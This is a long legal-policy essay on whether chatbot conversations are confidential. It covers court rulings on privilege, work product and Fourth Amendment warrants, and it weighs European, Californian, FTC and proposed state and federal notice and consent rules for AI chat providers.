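Patti and Rakoff disagree most clearly over who can create work product. Patti relied on the federal rule for civil cases, which covers material prepared by a party "or its representative", so a party can create it alone. Rakoff limited it to material prepared by lawyers and people working for them. Some of this difference arises because Warner had no lawyer and was doing a lawyer's job herself, and because the civil rule did not govern Heppner's criminal case. But Rakoff also rejected an earlier civil decision, *Shih v. Petal Card*, in which a judge had protected a plaintiff's own communications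 without requiring a lawyer's direction. He would therefore probably disagree with Patti's approach in at least some civil cases too.

Rakoff and Patti also disagree about whether typing into a chatbot amounts to telling another person. Rakoff thought Heppner had shared his notes with a third party, while Patti thought Warner had used a tool. The distinction matters more for attorney-client privilege than for work product protection. Telling a friend what your lawyer said usually waives the privilege, but showing the friend your notes for trial doesn't usually waive work product protection unless the friend is likely to pass them to your opponent.

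### The rulings since

Later judges have mostly sided with users who were preparing for litigation. In *Morgan v. V2X*, decided in March 2026, a man was suing for employment discrimination without a lawyer, according to Kilpatrick Townsend's *Recent Decisions Spark Questions on Generative AI, Privilege, and Privacy Expectations*. The Colorado federal court accepted that chatbot providers collect data for training and other purposes, but still found it "entirely reasonable for a person to expect some privacy and confidentiality" even when they know a company is storing what they type.

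Rakoff took nearly the opposite view of confidentiality. The Colorado court assumed that users know about the storage and still found their expectation reasonable, while Rakoff treated the same kind of knowledge as proof that Heppner could not have had such an expectation.

*Assini v Hayward* (Fischer, 2026) followed *Morgan* in a New York business dispute. The plaintiffs had subpoenaed OpenAI directly for a defendant's prompts and uploads and the AI's answers, including everything that mentioned the plaintiffs, their company or the claims in the case. The defendant, John Recchio, was representing himself. Justice Fischer quashed the subpoena, so OpenAI did not have to produce anything unless a court later ordered it to. She disapproved of how Recchio had used AI in the lawsuit and warned him that he could face sanctions if he broke the court's rules on it.

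The day before, Texas judge Grant Dorfman had ruled that a non-lawyer's chats with ChatGPT can be protected as work product under Texas rules, according to Foley & Lardner's *Texas Business Court Weighs In on Discoverability of AI Prompts* (2026). He ruled after privately reviewing conversations that a car company had withheld. Companies generally can't appear in court without a lawyer, so this protection probably isn't limited to people representing themselves.

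| Case (2026) | Who used the chatbot | Did they have a lawyer? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Heppner*, federal court, New York | Criminal defendant | Yes | No privilege and no work product protection |
| *Warner*, federal court, Michigan | Civil plaintiff | No | Work product protection |
| *Morgan*, federal court, Colorado | Civil plaintiff | No | Work product protection available |
| *Tate Group*, Texas Business Court | Non-lawyer whose chats the plaintiff company withheld | Probably, through the company | Chats can be work product |
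| *Assini*, state trial court, New York | Civil defendant | No | Subpoena to OpenAI quashed |

New England Biz Law Update (2026) also finds that courts have reached the same conclusion in several cases about people representing themselves. But these are all trial courts, and an appeals court could disagree.

The rulings also do not protect ordinary confiding in a chatbot. The worker who asked about the payroll files on the evening of their resignation was frightened and curious, and nobody had yet threatened to sue, so it would be hard to show that they wrote the message to prepare for litigation. In New York, Recchio's kind of protection covers only material that the person prepared solely for litigation.

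### Do police need a warrant for chats?

The constitutional question matters most when police want chats from a provider without showing a judge probable cause. The Stored Communications Act probably already requires a warrant, as Pfefferkorn argues, but Congress could change that law.

Since 1967, the Supreme Court has generally held that the government carries out a Fourth Amendment search when it intrudes on something a person seeks to keep private and society accepts that expectation as reasonable. The main obstacle for chatbot users is the third-party doctrine. In *United States v. Miller* (1976), the Court held that a bank customer had no reasonable expectation of privacy in cheques and deposit slips held by the bank, because he had voluntarily revealed his affairs to the bank and taken the risk that it would tell the government. The Court applied the same reasoning to the phone numbers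 a person dials in *Smith v. Maryland* (1979). Applied literally, the doctrine would cover every message sent to a chatbot company.

In *United States v. Warshak* (2010), a federal appeals court held that the government generally needs a warrant to obtain the contents of emails from a provider. The court found the customer's expectation of privacy reasonable even though the provider could open the emails and had a contractual right to do so in some circumstances. But it left open whether a provider could remove that expectation by stating that it would audit and monitor its customers' emails. Chatbot providers that scan chats for dangerous content and send some to human reviewers are closer to that situation than the provider in *Warshak* was.

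In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court refused to apply the third-party doctrine to a week of location records police had obtained from a suspect's phone company. The records revealed far more than deposit slips did. The suspect also hadn't shared them in any ordinary sense, because a phone produces them just by being on.

In *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), the government argued before the U.S. Supreme Court that *Carpenter* did not apply. Police suspected Okello Chatrie of robbing a credit union, and he had switched on a Google feature called Location History. The government argued that he had chosen to share his movements, since people can own a phone without using that feature. Justice Elena Kagan, writing for five justices, rejected that argument.

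Kagan noted that Google had repeatedly prompted people to turn the feature on and had warned Android users that their devices would not "work correctly" without it. The prompt left out how often and how precisely Google would record their location, and how it might give the records to the government. More fundamentally, almost everything people do on a smartphone requires them to opt in to something, and Kagan did not think they gave up their privacy from the government by doing ordinary things with their phones.

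According to WilmerHale's *The Fourth Amendment Moves to the Cloud* (2026), the vote was 6–3, but the sixth justice in the majority, Neil Gorsuch, wanted to abandon the expectation-of-privacy test. Only five justices therefore endorsed Kagan's reasoning.

That reasoning helps chatbot users considerably. Kagan compared location records to emails, documents and photographs, which people reasonably regard as their own even when Google stores them. Chat histories are similar, since users return to them as they would to a notebook, and they can reveal much more than location records. Kagan also acknowledged that Google used location records to improve its apps, but this did not defeat Chatrie's claim. By analogy, using chats to train AI models might not defeat a chatbot user's claim either.

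But the Court ruled only on location records. Kagan reasoned in part that people had not really shared these records, because they did not want Google to look at or use them. A chatbot user does want the provider's system to use the message, because it cannot answer otherwise. Much may depend on whether judges think wanting a machine to process your words is the same as wanting a company to have them.

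Searches are a closer comparison to AI chats than location records are, but the precedents on searches are less favourable to privacy. According to Fallon, Pennsylvania's highest court held in *Commonwealth v. Kurtz* (2025) that people generally have no reasonable expectation of privacy in unprotected Google search records. That decision came before *Chatrie*, so a judge who reached the same result now would have to explain why typing a search isn't one of the ordinary things people do with a phone.

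The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, argues that police need a warrant for chats because the Fourth Amendment has long protected the content of private communications, including letters and emails. It warns that people would stop asking questions such as how to get abortion pills or escape an abusive relationship if the government could freely read the answers. The Supreme Court has never ruled on chats, and Perkins Coie's conference panel considered the question open, so EFF is too confident when it says this protection "already exists". But its argument is stronger since *Chatrie*, a case in which EFF had joined a brief.

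Even if the Supreme Court agreed with EFF, Heppner would have been no better off, because the FBI had a warrant. The Fourth Amendment also restricts only the government, so it would not stop the employer's lawyers from demanding the worker's chat in discovery.

### What if judges asked what users understood?

Lawyers distinguish actual notice, where a person knew something, from constructive notice, where a court treats them as knowing it because they had a fair chance to find out. Rakoff used constructive notice. This is more practical because it is much easier to prove what a policy contained on a given date than to prove who read it. It also avoids rewarding people for not reading the policy.

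However, constructive notice often misdescribes what people expect. In the 2022 national survey, a third of American adults thought that a site with a privacy policy would not share their information without permission. The existence of a policy leads these people to expect privacy, but a judge may use its contents to find that they had no such expectation.

Kagan's approach in *Chatrie* came closer to what users actually understand. She considered what Google told people on the screen where they made the choice, and what "sharing" normally means. Under that approach, a judge in a case like Heppner's would give less weight to Anthropic's full policy and more to what Claude's users saw when they signed up and typed.

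A test of each person's actual understanding would go further, but it would create new problems. Opponents would ask whether the user had read the policy, changed the training setting or ever asked the chatbot about subpoenas. The best evidence might be in the chats the opponents were trying to obtain, so a judge would often have to read them privately first. Users' answers could also depend on how the question was worded. Malki and colleagues' survey showed that many people who have never considered that the authorities might obtain a chat will still call it possible when asked.

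Careful users would have less protection than careless ones. A privacy lawyer who had studied OpenAI's policy could lose a claim that a teenager who clicked past it would win. Providers would also have a strange incentive to bury any warning about courts, because putting it clearly beside the text box would weaken their users' claims to confidentiality.

The Supreme Court considered a version of this problem in *Smith*. If the government announced on national television that it would start entering homes without warrants, people might stop expecting privacy there. The justices did not think such an announcement could settle what the Constitution protects, and suggested that courts would then have to ask what people are entitled to expect.

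A test of actual understanding would change little for most chatbot users in legal trouble. Heppner would still have been talking to a chatbot rather than a lawyer. The worker would still have to hand over the chat about the payroll files, because parties must produce relevant documents in discovery even if they believed nobody else would see them. The test would matter mainly to people who could lose a legal privilege, such as the client who pasted the divorce lawyer's email into a chat.

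Curl and Kshirsagar propose a more workable test for such cases, in which judges would ask whether the person prepared the material for a lawyer, whether it reveals privileged communications, and whether the person took reasonable steps to keep it confidential. Under this test, a client who turned off training and used a temporary chat would have a better claim than one who posted the lawyer's advice through a public link, whether or not either had opened the privacy policy.

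## What do notice and consent laws require of a chatbot?

A judge deciding whether a chat was confidential, as in Heppner's case, considers what the user could reasonably expect. Regulators consider whether the company told users enough, told them clearly, and got permission where the law requires it. The same privacy policy could therefore count against a user in court and still be too obscure to satisfy a regulator.

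Under both European and Californian law, a setting that allows training on chats would not count as consent if it is on by default. But both often allow a company to use chats without consent. None of the main laws in either place plainly requires a warning beside the text box that a court can obtain the chat. The chatbot laws that American states passed in 2025 and 2026 mostly require notice that the user is talking to a machine.

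### When does European law require consent?

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to companies that offer a chatbot to people in the EU, wherever they are based. Article 5 requires these companies to handle personal data lawfully, fairly and transparently. Each use of the data is lawful only if it has at least one of six grounds. Consent is one, and the others include carrying out a contract with the person, obeying a legal obligation, and pursuing "legitimate interests" that the person's rights do not outweigh.

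If the worker with the payroll files lived in Lyon, OpenAI could rely on its contract with the worker as its legal basis for answering the question, and on a legal obligation for giving the chat to a French court. For training, OpenAI has relied on legitimate interests. All three uses could be lawful without the worker's consent.

A company that relies on legitimate interests must show that its interest is genuine, that it needs the data to pursue that interest, and that the effect on people does not override it. People can also object to this use of their data, and a training opt-out is one way to let them. So a training setting that is on by default may be acceptable if people can object by turning it off, even though leaving it on would not count as consent.

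When a company relies on consent, the GDPR requires that consent to be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, and expressed through a statement or a clear affirmative action. The regulation's preamble rules out silence, inactivity and pre-ticked boxes. In 2019, the EU's highest court ruled that people entering Planet49, an online lottery, did not consent to tracking cookies by leaving a pre-ticked box ticked.

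Article 7 also requires the company to be able to prove that it got consent, to keep the request clearly distinguishable from other matters, and to make consent as easy to withdraw as to give. When judging whether consent was free, regulators also consider whether the company made people agree to something the service did not need before they could use it.

Anthropic's 2025 screen presented new terms alongside a training switch that was already on. It would fail this test for anyone who just pressed the button to accept, so in Europe Anthropic would need another legal ground for training on that person's chats. If the switch had started off, a user who read the screen and turned it on would have given much better evidence of consent.

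Article 9 of the GDPR gives extra protection to data about health, sexuality, religion and political opinions. A company that handles such data needs an additional justification, such as explicit consent, and its legitimate interests do not qualify. A provider might therefore need consent to train on conversations about illness even if it did not need it for conversations about recipes. Separating the two reliably would be hard, because people often mention a diagnosis while asking about something else.

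### What must European users be told?

Article 13 of the GDPR lists what a company must tell people when it collects personal data from them. Among other things, the company must state the purpose and legal ground for each use, the recipients or categories of recipients, and how long it will keep the data or how it will decide when to delete it. Article 12 requires the company to present this information concisely, in clear and plain language, and in a form that is easy to find.

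These duties apply even when the company does not need consent, so a provider that could lawfully train on the worker's chat without asking would still have to disclose the training. OpenAI says it deletes most chats within 30 days of the user's request, which is fairly specific, although the exceptions are open-ended. Christakis found no clear retention period in DeepSeek's policy, which would probably fall short unless it explained how the company decides how long to keep chats.

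The rule on recipients is less helpful to someone worried about the law, because the GDPR's definition of a recipient excludes public authorities that receive data for a particular inquiry under EU or national law. A provider could therefore give a complete list of recipients without mentioning the French police. It must still state its purposes, which include obeying legal demands. This probably explains why the Gemini privacy page mentions "legal process" in an entry about European law and nowhere more prominent.

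In 2018, European regulators' joint working party issued guidelines recommending layered privacy notices, with a short first layer that links to the details. The first layer should cover the uses of personal data that affect people most and any that could surprise them. The guidelines also say that privacy information in an app should never be more than "two taps away".

By that standard, human review belongs in the first layer, because fewer than half of the UK users in Malki and colleagues' survey had considered that staff might read their chats. Disclosure to a court belongs there too. Finding OpenAI's passages on legal demands takes four steps, but this does not automatically break the two-tap guideline, which applies to reaching the privacy information, not a specific paragraph within it. Still, a provider that leaves both human review and court disclosure out of the first layer would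 have trouble showing that it followed the advice about surprises.

The guidelines also criticise vague statements of purpose, such as telling people that a company may use their data to develop new services. OpenAI's label "Improve the model for everyone" is similarly vague, but the explanation next to it can fix this if it mentions the user's chats.

### Can a provider make users responsible?

Providers often ask people not to type anything sensitive. In 2023 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, set up a taskforce on ChatGPT. The taskforce's May 2024 report gave preliminary views on how far such requests protect the company.

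The taskforce reasoned that, under the fairness principle in Article 5, a company may not transfer the risks of its business to the people whose data it handles, for instance through a term that makes users responsible for what they type. OpenAI offers ChatGPT to the public, so it should assume that people will sooner or later enter personal data. It can't answer a complaint by saying it told them not to. The taskforce also thought OpenAI should clearly and demonstrably tell users if it may train on their chats.

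Christakis draws on the Board's position to argue that warnings are not enough when the product keeps encouraging people to confide. His praise for Google's warning about reviewers is consistent with this, because that warning would be unfair only if Google used it to escape its own duties, for example by keeping a medical confession longer than necessary on the grounds that the user should not have typed it.

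The report does not bind courts, and it describes investigations that were still under way. The taskforce focused mainly on training and on personal data appearing in answers. Its reasoning does not give users a right to keep a chat out of a lawsuit, because a company that obeys a valid court order is not transferring a business risk to users.

### The Italian fine and how it fell

Italy's privacy regulator, the Garante, tried to enforce these rules against OpenAI. Its *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024) traces the investigation to press reports of a technical fault in ChatGPT on 20 March 2023. The fault let some users see the titles of other people's chats.

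The regulator fined OpenAI €15 million after finding that the company had trained ChatGPT on personal data "without having an adequate legal basis" and had broken its duties to inform users, according to Nairametrics' *OpenAI fined 15 million euros for using personal data to train ChatGPT* (2024). The regulator also ordered OpenAI to run a media campaign explaining model training to the public. In effect, it recognised that a corrected privacy policy would not reach many of the people concerned.

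OpenAI challenged the decision before the Tribunale di Roma (2026), which suspended it in March 2025 and annulled it on 18 March 2026, cancelling both the fine and the campaign. The judge annulled the decision on a single point of jurisdiction and never examined whether OpenAI had complied with the GDPR, according to an analysis by Christakis and Giulio Monga reported in PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed*. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) described the ruling, a day after it was issued, as overturning the substance of the regulator's decision, but the court's full reasons, which appeared in late May, do not support that description.

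Under the GDPR, a company with a main base in one EU country answers mostly to that country's regulator. OpenAI made Ireland its European base in early 2024, before the Italian decision. According to *OpenAI's €15M ChatGPT fine, annulled in 2026*, the deciding issue was that the Irish regulator had become the lead authority, and Irish scrutiny of OpenAI continues.

WSGR's *OpenAI Prevails in Landmark Italian AI and GDPR Enforcement Case* (2026) lists the ruling among the law firm's successes for clients. The ruling was a victory for OpenAI, but it gives other providers no guidance on what they must tell users. The Garante's findings on notice are now only the opinion of a regulator that lacked the power to act on them.

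In July 2026 the Garante fined Character Technologies, the American company behind Character.AI, €158,000 for several violations, including shortcomings in its privacy notice, according to Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *AI*. The fine was about one per cent of OpenAI's. Character Technologies had also been late to appoint a representative in the EU, which companies with no base there must do. Without such a base, it could not have used OpenAI's jurisdictional argument.

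### The AI Act's notice is about machines

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act contains the Act's main transparency rules. Providers must design AI systems that interact with people to tell users that they are dealing with AI, unless this would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person. The notice must be clear and given no later than the first interaction.

Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires providers to tell users that they are talking to an AI, which someone who opens an app called ChatGPT already knows. This duty does not cover who can read the conversation, how long the provider keeps it or whether a court can demand it. Article 50 also covers the labelling of AI-generated content, which has little to do with a user's own words.

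The Act's original text set 2 August 2026 as the date for Article 50. According to Orrick's *AI Law Center* (2026), most of the Act's other provisions had the same date, though EU lawmakers had already agreed to change some of them. The GDPR also applies, so a provider that complies with Article 50 must still meet its duties under Articles 12 and 13 of the GDPR.

### When is silence deceptive in the United States?

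The United States has no general federal privacy law like the GDPR. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main consumer protection agency, relies mostly on a ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. Under its 1983 policy statement, a practice is deceptive if:

- it involves a statement, omission or practice that is likely to mislead consumers;
- the consumers it misleads are acting reasonably in the circumstances;
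- the point is material, meaning that it is likely to affect what they choose or do.

A chatbot company is easiest to challenge when it breaks its own privacy promise. OpenAI's policy requires police to have a warrant to get users' chats, except in emergencies. If OpenAI routinely ignored that rule, the FTC could argue that the policy had misled people about something that mattered to them. In 2023 the FTC took action against BetterHelp, an online counselling service, alleging that it had promised to keep users' health information private and then shared it for advertising. BetterHelp agreed to pay $7.8 million.

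A company's failure to mention something users would like to know is deceptive only if it leaves a false impression that the company's own words or conduct created. A chatbot with a bare text box and no claims about privacy might therefore be safe. A provider that called a mode "private" or "incognito" and kept a readable copy for 30 days would be at greater legal risk, because the name could lead a reasonable person to expect otherwise.

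The FTC does not let companies correct a misleading impression with fine print. In 2009 it brought a case against Sears, which had paid customers $10 to install software that it said would track their "online browsing". The software also recorded things like bank statements, prescription records and library borrowing. Sears had disclosed this accurately, but deep in a long licence agreement, and the FTC alleged that the disclosure was inadequate. Sears settled, so no court ruled on the allegation.

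The case against Sears was stronger than one against a typical chatbot would be, because Sears had described the tracking itself in misleadingly narrow terms. But the same principle would apply to a provider that told users a file was "only visible to you" and explained in another document that staff could open it. Whether the provider misled users would depend on the rest of the screen, and on whether a reasonable user would think the file was hidden from everyone else or only from other customers.

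The FTC generally defines a "clear and conspicuous" disclosure as one that ordinary people will easily notice and understand. In recent rules and settlements, it has added that an online disclosure should be unavoidable, so a link to a privacy policy would fail. But this standard governs only how a company makes a disclosure that is already required, and no federal rule requires companies to tell users that a court can obtain their chats.

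### What California adds

California's consumer privacy law requires large companies to give a "notice at collection" before or when they collect personal information. The notice must state what categories of information the company collects, why it collects them, whether it sells or shares the information, and how long it intends to keep each category or how it decides. Online, a company can satisfy the rule with a conspicuous link to the relevant section of its privacy policy.

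This is more than the FTC requires, but a person can still type a confession without opening the link. The list also omits subpoenas and human review. A provider must say that it uses chats to improve its products, but it doesn't have to say that a contractor may read them.

California defines consent almost as strictly as the GDPR does. Consent must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, and must relate to a narrowly defined purpose. Users do not consent by accepting broad terms of use that mix data practices with unrelated matters, or by agreeing through dark patterns, which are designs that steer people towards a choice or make it hard to refuse.

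The law mostly lets people opt out and requires consent only in certain situations, such as when a company wants to use information for a purpose that people would not reasonably expect. To judge what people would expect, regulators consider the relationship between the company and the person, the kind of information and how prominently the company disclosed the purpose. A user could argue that nobody who confides in a chatbot about a marriage expects to be supplying training data. OpenAI could reply that training on chats is widely known and that OpenAI discloses it on its settings page. Surveys of awareness disagree so much that either side could cite one in support.

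### Clicking "agree"

Courts use another test to decide whether a person has accepted a website's terms. A user who actually knew the terms and went ahead is usually bound by them. In *Berman v. Freedom Financial Network* (2022), the federal appeals court for the western states held that other users are bound only if the website gave reasonably conspicuous notice of the terms and the user did something, such as click a button, that unambiguously showed agreement.

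The websites in *Berman* put their notice in tiny grey type and had users press a button marked "continue". The court refused to hold the users to the terms. In *Meyer v. Uber* (2017), a New York appeals court had held a user to terms that were visibly linked below the registration button on an uncluttered screen. Neither court required the company to prove that anyone had read the terms.

Contract law requires much less for agreement than European or Californian privacy law requires for consent. A chatbot's sign-up screen could bind the worker to OpenAI's terms, including a rule on where to bring a lawsuit, without showing that the worker had agreed to a specific use of the payroll story. Judges who treat a clicked button as proof that a user gave up confidentiality, as Rakoff came close to doing, apply a contract-law test that privacy law has largely rejected for consent.

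California's wiretap law separately requires everyone in a confidential conversation to consent to being recorded. People have sued companies over the customer-service chatbots on their websites, arguing that the chatbots recorded them without adequate consent. The law firm Baker Botts (2026) counted two such cases in 2021 and 30 in 2025. It warns companies that telling visitors they are talking to AI does not amount to getting their consent to be recorded. The plaintiffs sue the business that uses the chatbot, and usually not the company that built it. Someone who types directly to ChatGPT would have a weaker claim, because OpenAI is the intended recipient of the message.

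### Do state chatbot laws require a privacy notice?

American legislators introduced nearly 126 chatbot bills across 37 states in 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026). Gluck and Fryc (2026), who compile it, sort the bills by what they require, including notices that the chatbot is not human, warnings about professional advice, public safety reports, and limits on training, advertising and data sharing. None of their categories covers telling users who can read their chats.

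*What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) describes the laws that twelve states have passed on companion chatbots. All twelve require providers to tell users clearly that they are communicating with AI, and to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. Most also protect minors. The laws in New York, California and Hawaii are in force, and the other nine take effect in 2027. The paper's summary of the principles these laws share does not include a duty to tell users about human review of their chats, retention of them or legal demands for them.

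A survey of common themes could miss an unusual clause, so some state may still impose such a duty. The laws that come closest cover mental-health chatbots. Illinois, Nevada and Utah let AI play a limited role in therapy under strict disclosure and privacy conditions, according to MultiState's *State AI Chatbot Regulation Tackles Disclosure and Safety in 2026* (2026). Utah's law restricts the use of chat logs for advertising.

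Some rules may correct false ideas about privacy indirectly. Colorado's law restricts chatbots from presenting themselves as licensed professionals, including doctors and attorneys. A person who thinks they are talking to a lawyer may also think the conversation is privileged, so correcting the first belief could prevent the second. But the people Kwesi and colleagues found to be mistaken about HIPAA knew they were using a chatbot.

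The newest state laws focus on children. California's Adam's Law, signed on 10 September 2026, requires companies to determine every user's age or give everyone the protections for minors (Eichen and Leong, 2026, *Adam's Law*). It also restricts advertising and the use of data, and lets only parents change some default settings (Ashurst Perkins Coie, *Chatbot rules continue to evolve in California and Colorado*). New York's law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, bans 12 categories of unsafe features for minors (LaCasse, *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*).

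Limits on what a company does with a child's data can protect the child even if nobody reads a notice. They would probably not have protected R.K.C., the boy who sued the social media companies, because the defence lawyers obtained his chats through that lawsuit.

New Jersey is considering a broader bill that would cover ChatGPT, Claude and other general-purpose chatbots. Giella (2026) reports in *New Jersey bill aims to hold AI chatbots to a higher standard* that the bill would ban the sale of chat logs, restrict their use for advertising and training, and generally limit their retention to two years. A committee approved it on 19 October by five votes to one, with one abstention or absence, and it went to the Assembly's appropriations committee. The bill's text comes from a model bill that also has a version in Congress.

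### The People-First Chatbot Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *People-First Chatbot Act* (2026) has the strictest consent rule of the American proposals described here. A provider could train on an adult's chats only after getting "affirmative consent", and could not train on a minor's chats at all. The provider could not charge more or offer worse service to people who refused.

Under the bill, a provider would have to ask for affirmative consent in a conspicuous, standalone disclosure that describes the use in easy language. The option to refuse would have to be at least as prominent as the option to agree and take no more steps. The provider could not infer consent from inaction, continued use, or acceptance of general terms. Some of this wording closely follows California's definition, but unlike California, the bill would apply the definition to training on every adult's chats.

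OpenAI's current switch would not meet the bill's consent requirements because it is on by default, users don't have to answer a standalone request, and they must take five steps to refuse but none to agree. Anthropic's combined screen from 2025 would also fail. The bill makes an exception for adjusting a model to address risks of harm, so a provider could still use a flagged chat to improve its safety systems without asking the user.

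The bill forbids a provider to "represent that the input data or chat log of a user is confidential". This would stop a company from exploiting users' mistaken belief that a chat is like a visit to a lawyer. But a provider could comply by saying nothing about confidentiality, and users who held that belief would keep it.

The ban also has no exception for true claims. Even a company that encrypted chats so that its own staff could not read them would apparently be unable to call them confidential, though its users would benefit from knowing how its service differed from others. A ban on false or misleading claims would avoid this problem, and the FTC can largely enforce one already.

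The only notice the bill requires in every conversation is that the user is talking to an AI chatbot. The provider must show it before the first answer, every hour after that, and whenever the user asks whether the chatbot is a real person. The text must be at least as large as any other text on the interface. The worker would read that ChatGPT isn't human, which they already knew, but the bill would not require OpenAI to mention reviewers or courts. If OpenAI wanted to train on the chats, its consent request would mention training, but a provider that didn't train on chats wouldn't need to ask for that consent.

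The remedies are also weaker for transparency violations. A person injured by unlawful training could seek up to $10,000 per violation, but only $10,000 in total for all violations of the transparency rules, including false claims of confidentiality. Actual damages could be higher in either case, and a court could multiply an award by up to five if the provider acted knowingly.

The bill would also prevent companies from giving police access to chats without a warrant, according to the Office of Rep. Valerie Foushee's *Reps. Foushee, Casar Introduce Legislation to Protect Children and Americans’ Privacy* (2026). The bill's text is narrower than that description in one way, because it stops the government from compelling access but does not mention providers that volunteer chats. It may be stricter in another, because it refers to the section of federal law on wiretaps, which normally requires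 police to show that ordinary investigative methods have failed, would be unlikely to work or would be too dangerous.

Representatives Valerie Foushee and Greg Casar, both Democrats, introduced the bill on 9 July 2026 as H.R. 9619. PolicySoup's *H.R. 9619 (119th) Legislative Design* lists it as referred to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce. By August, Gluck and Fryc's tracker showed that three other federal chatbot bills had passed a committee or a chamber, but not this one. The bill will lapse if the current Congress does not pass it before ending on 3 January 2027. It therefore has little chance of becoming law in this form, though state legislators can copy it, as New Jersey's have.

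### Two disclosures, scored

The table applies each test to two common disclosures. The first is a training switch that is on by default, like OpenAI's. The second is a passage in a privacy policy saying that the company may share data with authorities or in response to legal process. The policy is assumed to be accurate and linked at sign-up. No court appears to have ruled on these exact disclosures, so the verdicts are estimates.

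| Test | Training switch set to "on" | Policy passage about legal requests |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR consent (Article 7) | Fails, because the user has done nothing | Not needed to obey a valid legal order |
| GDPR information (Articles 12 and 13) | Passes only if nearby text clearly explains that chats train models | Probably passes on content; doubtful on clarity and placement |
| GDPR fairness (Article 5) | Depends on how easily people can object | Passes, unless the provider uses it to excuse its own failings |
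| AI Act, Article 50 | Outside the rule | Outside the rule |
| FTC deception test | Probably passes if the explanation is accurate | Passes, unless the product suggests that chats are confidential |
| FTC "clear and conspicuous" standard | Fails if the user must search the settings to find it | Fails, but no general rule requires this disclosure to meet it |
| California notice at collection | Passes if a linked notice gives the purpose and retention period | Not one of the required items |
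| California consent | Fails, but training may not require consent | Fails, but a legal order does not require consent |
| Acceptance of online terms | Proves little, since the user took no action | Probably binds a user who clicked past a conspicuous link |
| State companion-chatbot laws | No common rule on this | No common rule on this |
| People-First Chatbot Act (proposed) | Fails | Allowed, but not required |

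The training switch fares poorly under laws that require consent. The passage about legal requests fares well under nearly all the laws, because most either don't require the disclosure or accept it in a document that few people open. The second result matters more to the worker, because a reform that fixed every training switch in the country would not make it any harder for the employer's lawyers to obtain the chat, or tell the worker that they can.

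### The case against mandatory notices

Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider, two American law professors, made the best-known argument against this approach in *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014). They argue that mandatory disclosure rarely improves people's decisions, whether in medicine, lending or online. They say a notice may be too long or complex to use, and even short notices add up because every legislator who requires one ignores the others competing for the same person's attention. They think lawmakers keep choosing disclosure because it is cheap and hardly anyone opposes it.

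Their argument is persuasive against Article 13's long list, and the evidence on privacy policies supports it. It is less persuasive against a single sentence shown when someone starts describing a dispute, an approach nobody seems to have tested. But accumulation would be a problem for that sentence too. Under the People-First Chatbot Act, it would compete for users' attention with an hourly announcement in the largest type on the screen.

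Some critics object that notices protect the company. A provider that discloses human review can continue it, and the disclosure may later help an opponent in court argue that the user had no reason to expect confidentiality. Limits on retention or training don't have this side effect. *People-First Chatbot Bill*, from EPIC, a privacy group that helped write the model bill, presents restrictions on the use of chat logs as a central part of it, alongside the notice that the chatbot is not human. By the same reasoning, the drafters should have been more interested in what users believe about courts, since a limit on training doesn't protect chat logs from a subpoena.

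Providers can also object that the government is forcing them to speak. Future of Privacy Forum's *The Chatbot Moment* (2026) notes that recurring notices raise this question under the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. The Supreme Court generally lets governments require factual, uncontroversial statements in commercial settings unless the requirement is unjustified or unduly burdensome. "A court can order us to disclose this chat" is factual and hard to dispute. The hourly notice and type-size requirements are more open to challenge. In 2018 the Court objected to a California rule that made some pregnancy centres put a 29-word statement in their advertisements in as many as 13 languages, because the statement could drown out the centres' own message.

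Another complaint is that each state will write a different notice. Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, favours transparency but warns that a patchwork of state laws would complicate compliance without protecting children well. Ross Barnes, an AI consultant whom Giella interviewed, expects companies to follow the strictest state's standard nationwide. That may work for a notice, since a provider can show the same sentence everywhere unless two states prescribe different wording.

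An executive order of December 2025 told the Attorney General to challenge state AI laws that conflict with federal policy, but exempted child safety protections. Baker Botts points out that an order alone cannot override state law, and that laws covering all users face more uncertainty than those for minors. A law requiring chatbots to warn adults that their chats could be subpoenaed would therefore face a greater legal risk than one requiring them to remind teenagers every three hours that they are talking to a machine.

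## Are better warnings enough, or must the technology or the law change?

Even if a state managed to require a warning about subpoenas, the warning would change only what users believe. Providers would still keep chats, and an employer's lawyers could demand them. The alternatives are to change the technology, so that the provider can't read or keep a chat, or to change the law, so that courts treat some chats more like conversations with a lawyer or doctor.

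### A warning in 32 words

A notice for American users might read:

> We store this chat, sometimes even after you delete it. Police can get it with a warrant, and a court can order you or us to give it to your opponent in a lawsuit.

This notice is accurate but incomplete. A provider can also report a user to the police on its own initiative, or hand over a chat without a warrant in an emergency. But judges have protected some chats that people wrote while preparing for a lawsuit. The notice also omits human review and the use of chats for training. Covering everything would take at least twice as many words, and fewer people would finish reading it. The notice shouldn't advise people to delete their chats, because a court can punish people who destroy evidence when they have reason to expect a lawsuit.

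If the provider showed the notice at sign-up, everyone would see it once, and the provider wouldn't need to know anything about them. But for most people that would be months before they had a dispute to discuss, on a screen they were trying to get past.

A permanent warning beside the text box would be visible when people need it, as they type. They would probably stop noticing it, as they do with other repeated warnings, but anyone who wondered whether their chats could be used in court could find the answer in seconds instead of searching two documents.

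A just-in-time notice would appear only when someone began to describe a legal or medical problem, so it requires software that can recognise one. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 chats concern a legal dispute, and the software catches 18 of them but wrongly flags 5% of the rest. Users would see the warning in 67 chats, 49 of them unrelated to a dispute. Most of the warnings would be false alarms, but they would interrupt far fewer chats than a warning in all 1,000.

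The software would also have to run on the user's phone. If it ran on the provider's servers, the provider would have the worker's admission about the payroll files before the worker saw the warning. Running the software on the phone would limit profiling too. Providers already scan messages for forbidden content, but a saved label showing that someone had raised a legal problem would be a new sensitive record. An opponent might demand it to show that the user knew they were in trouble.

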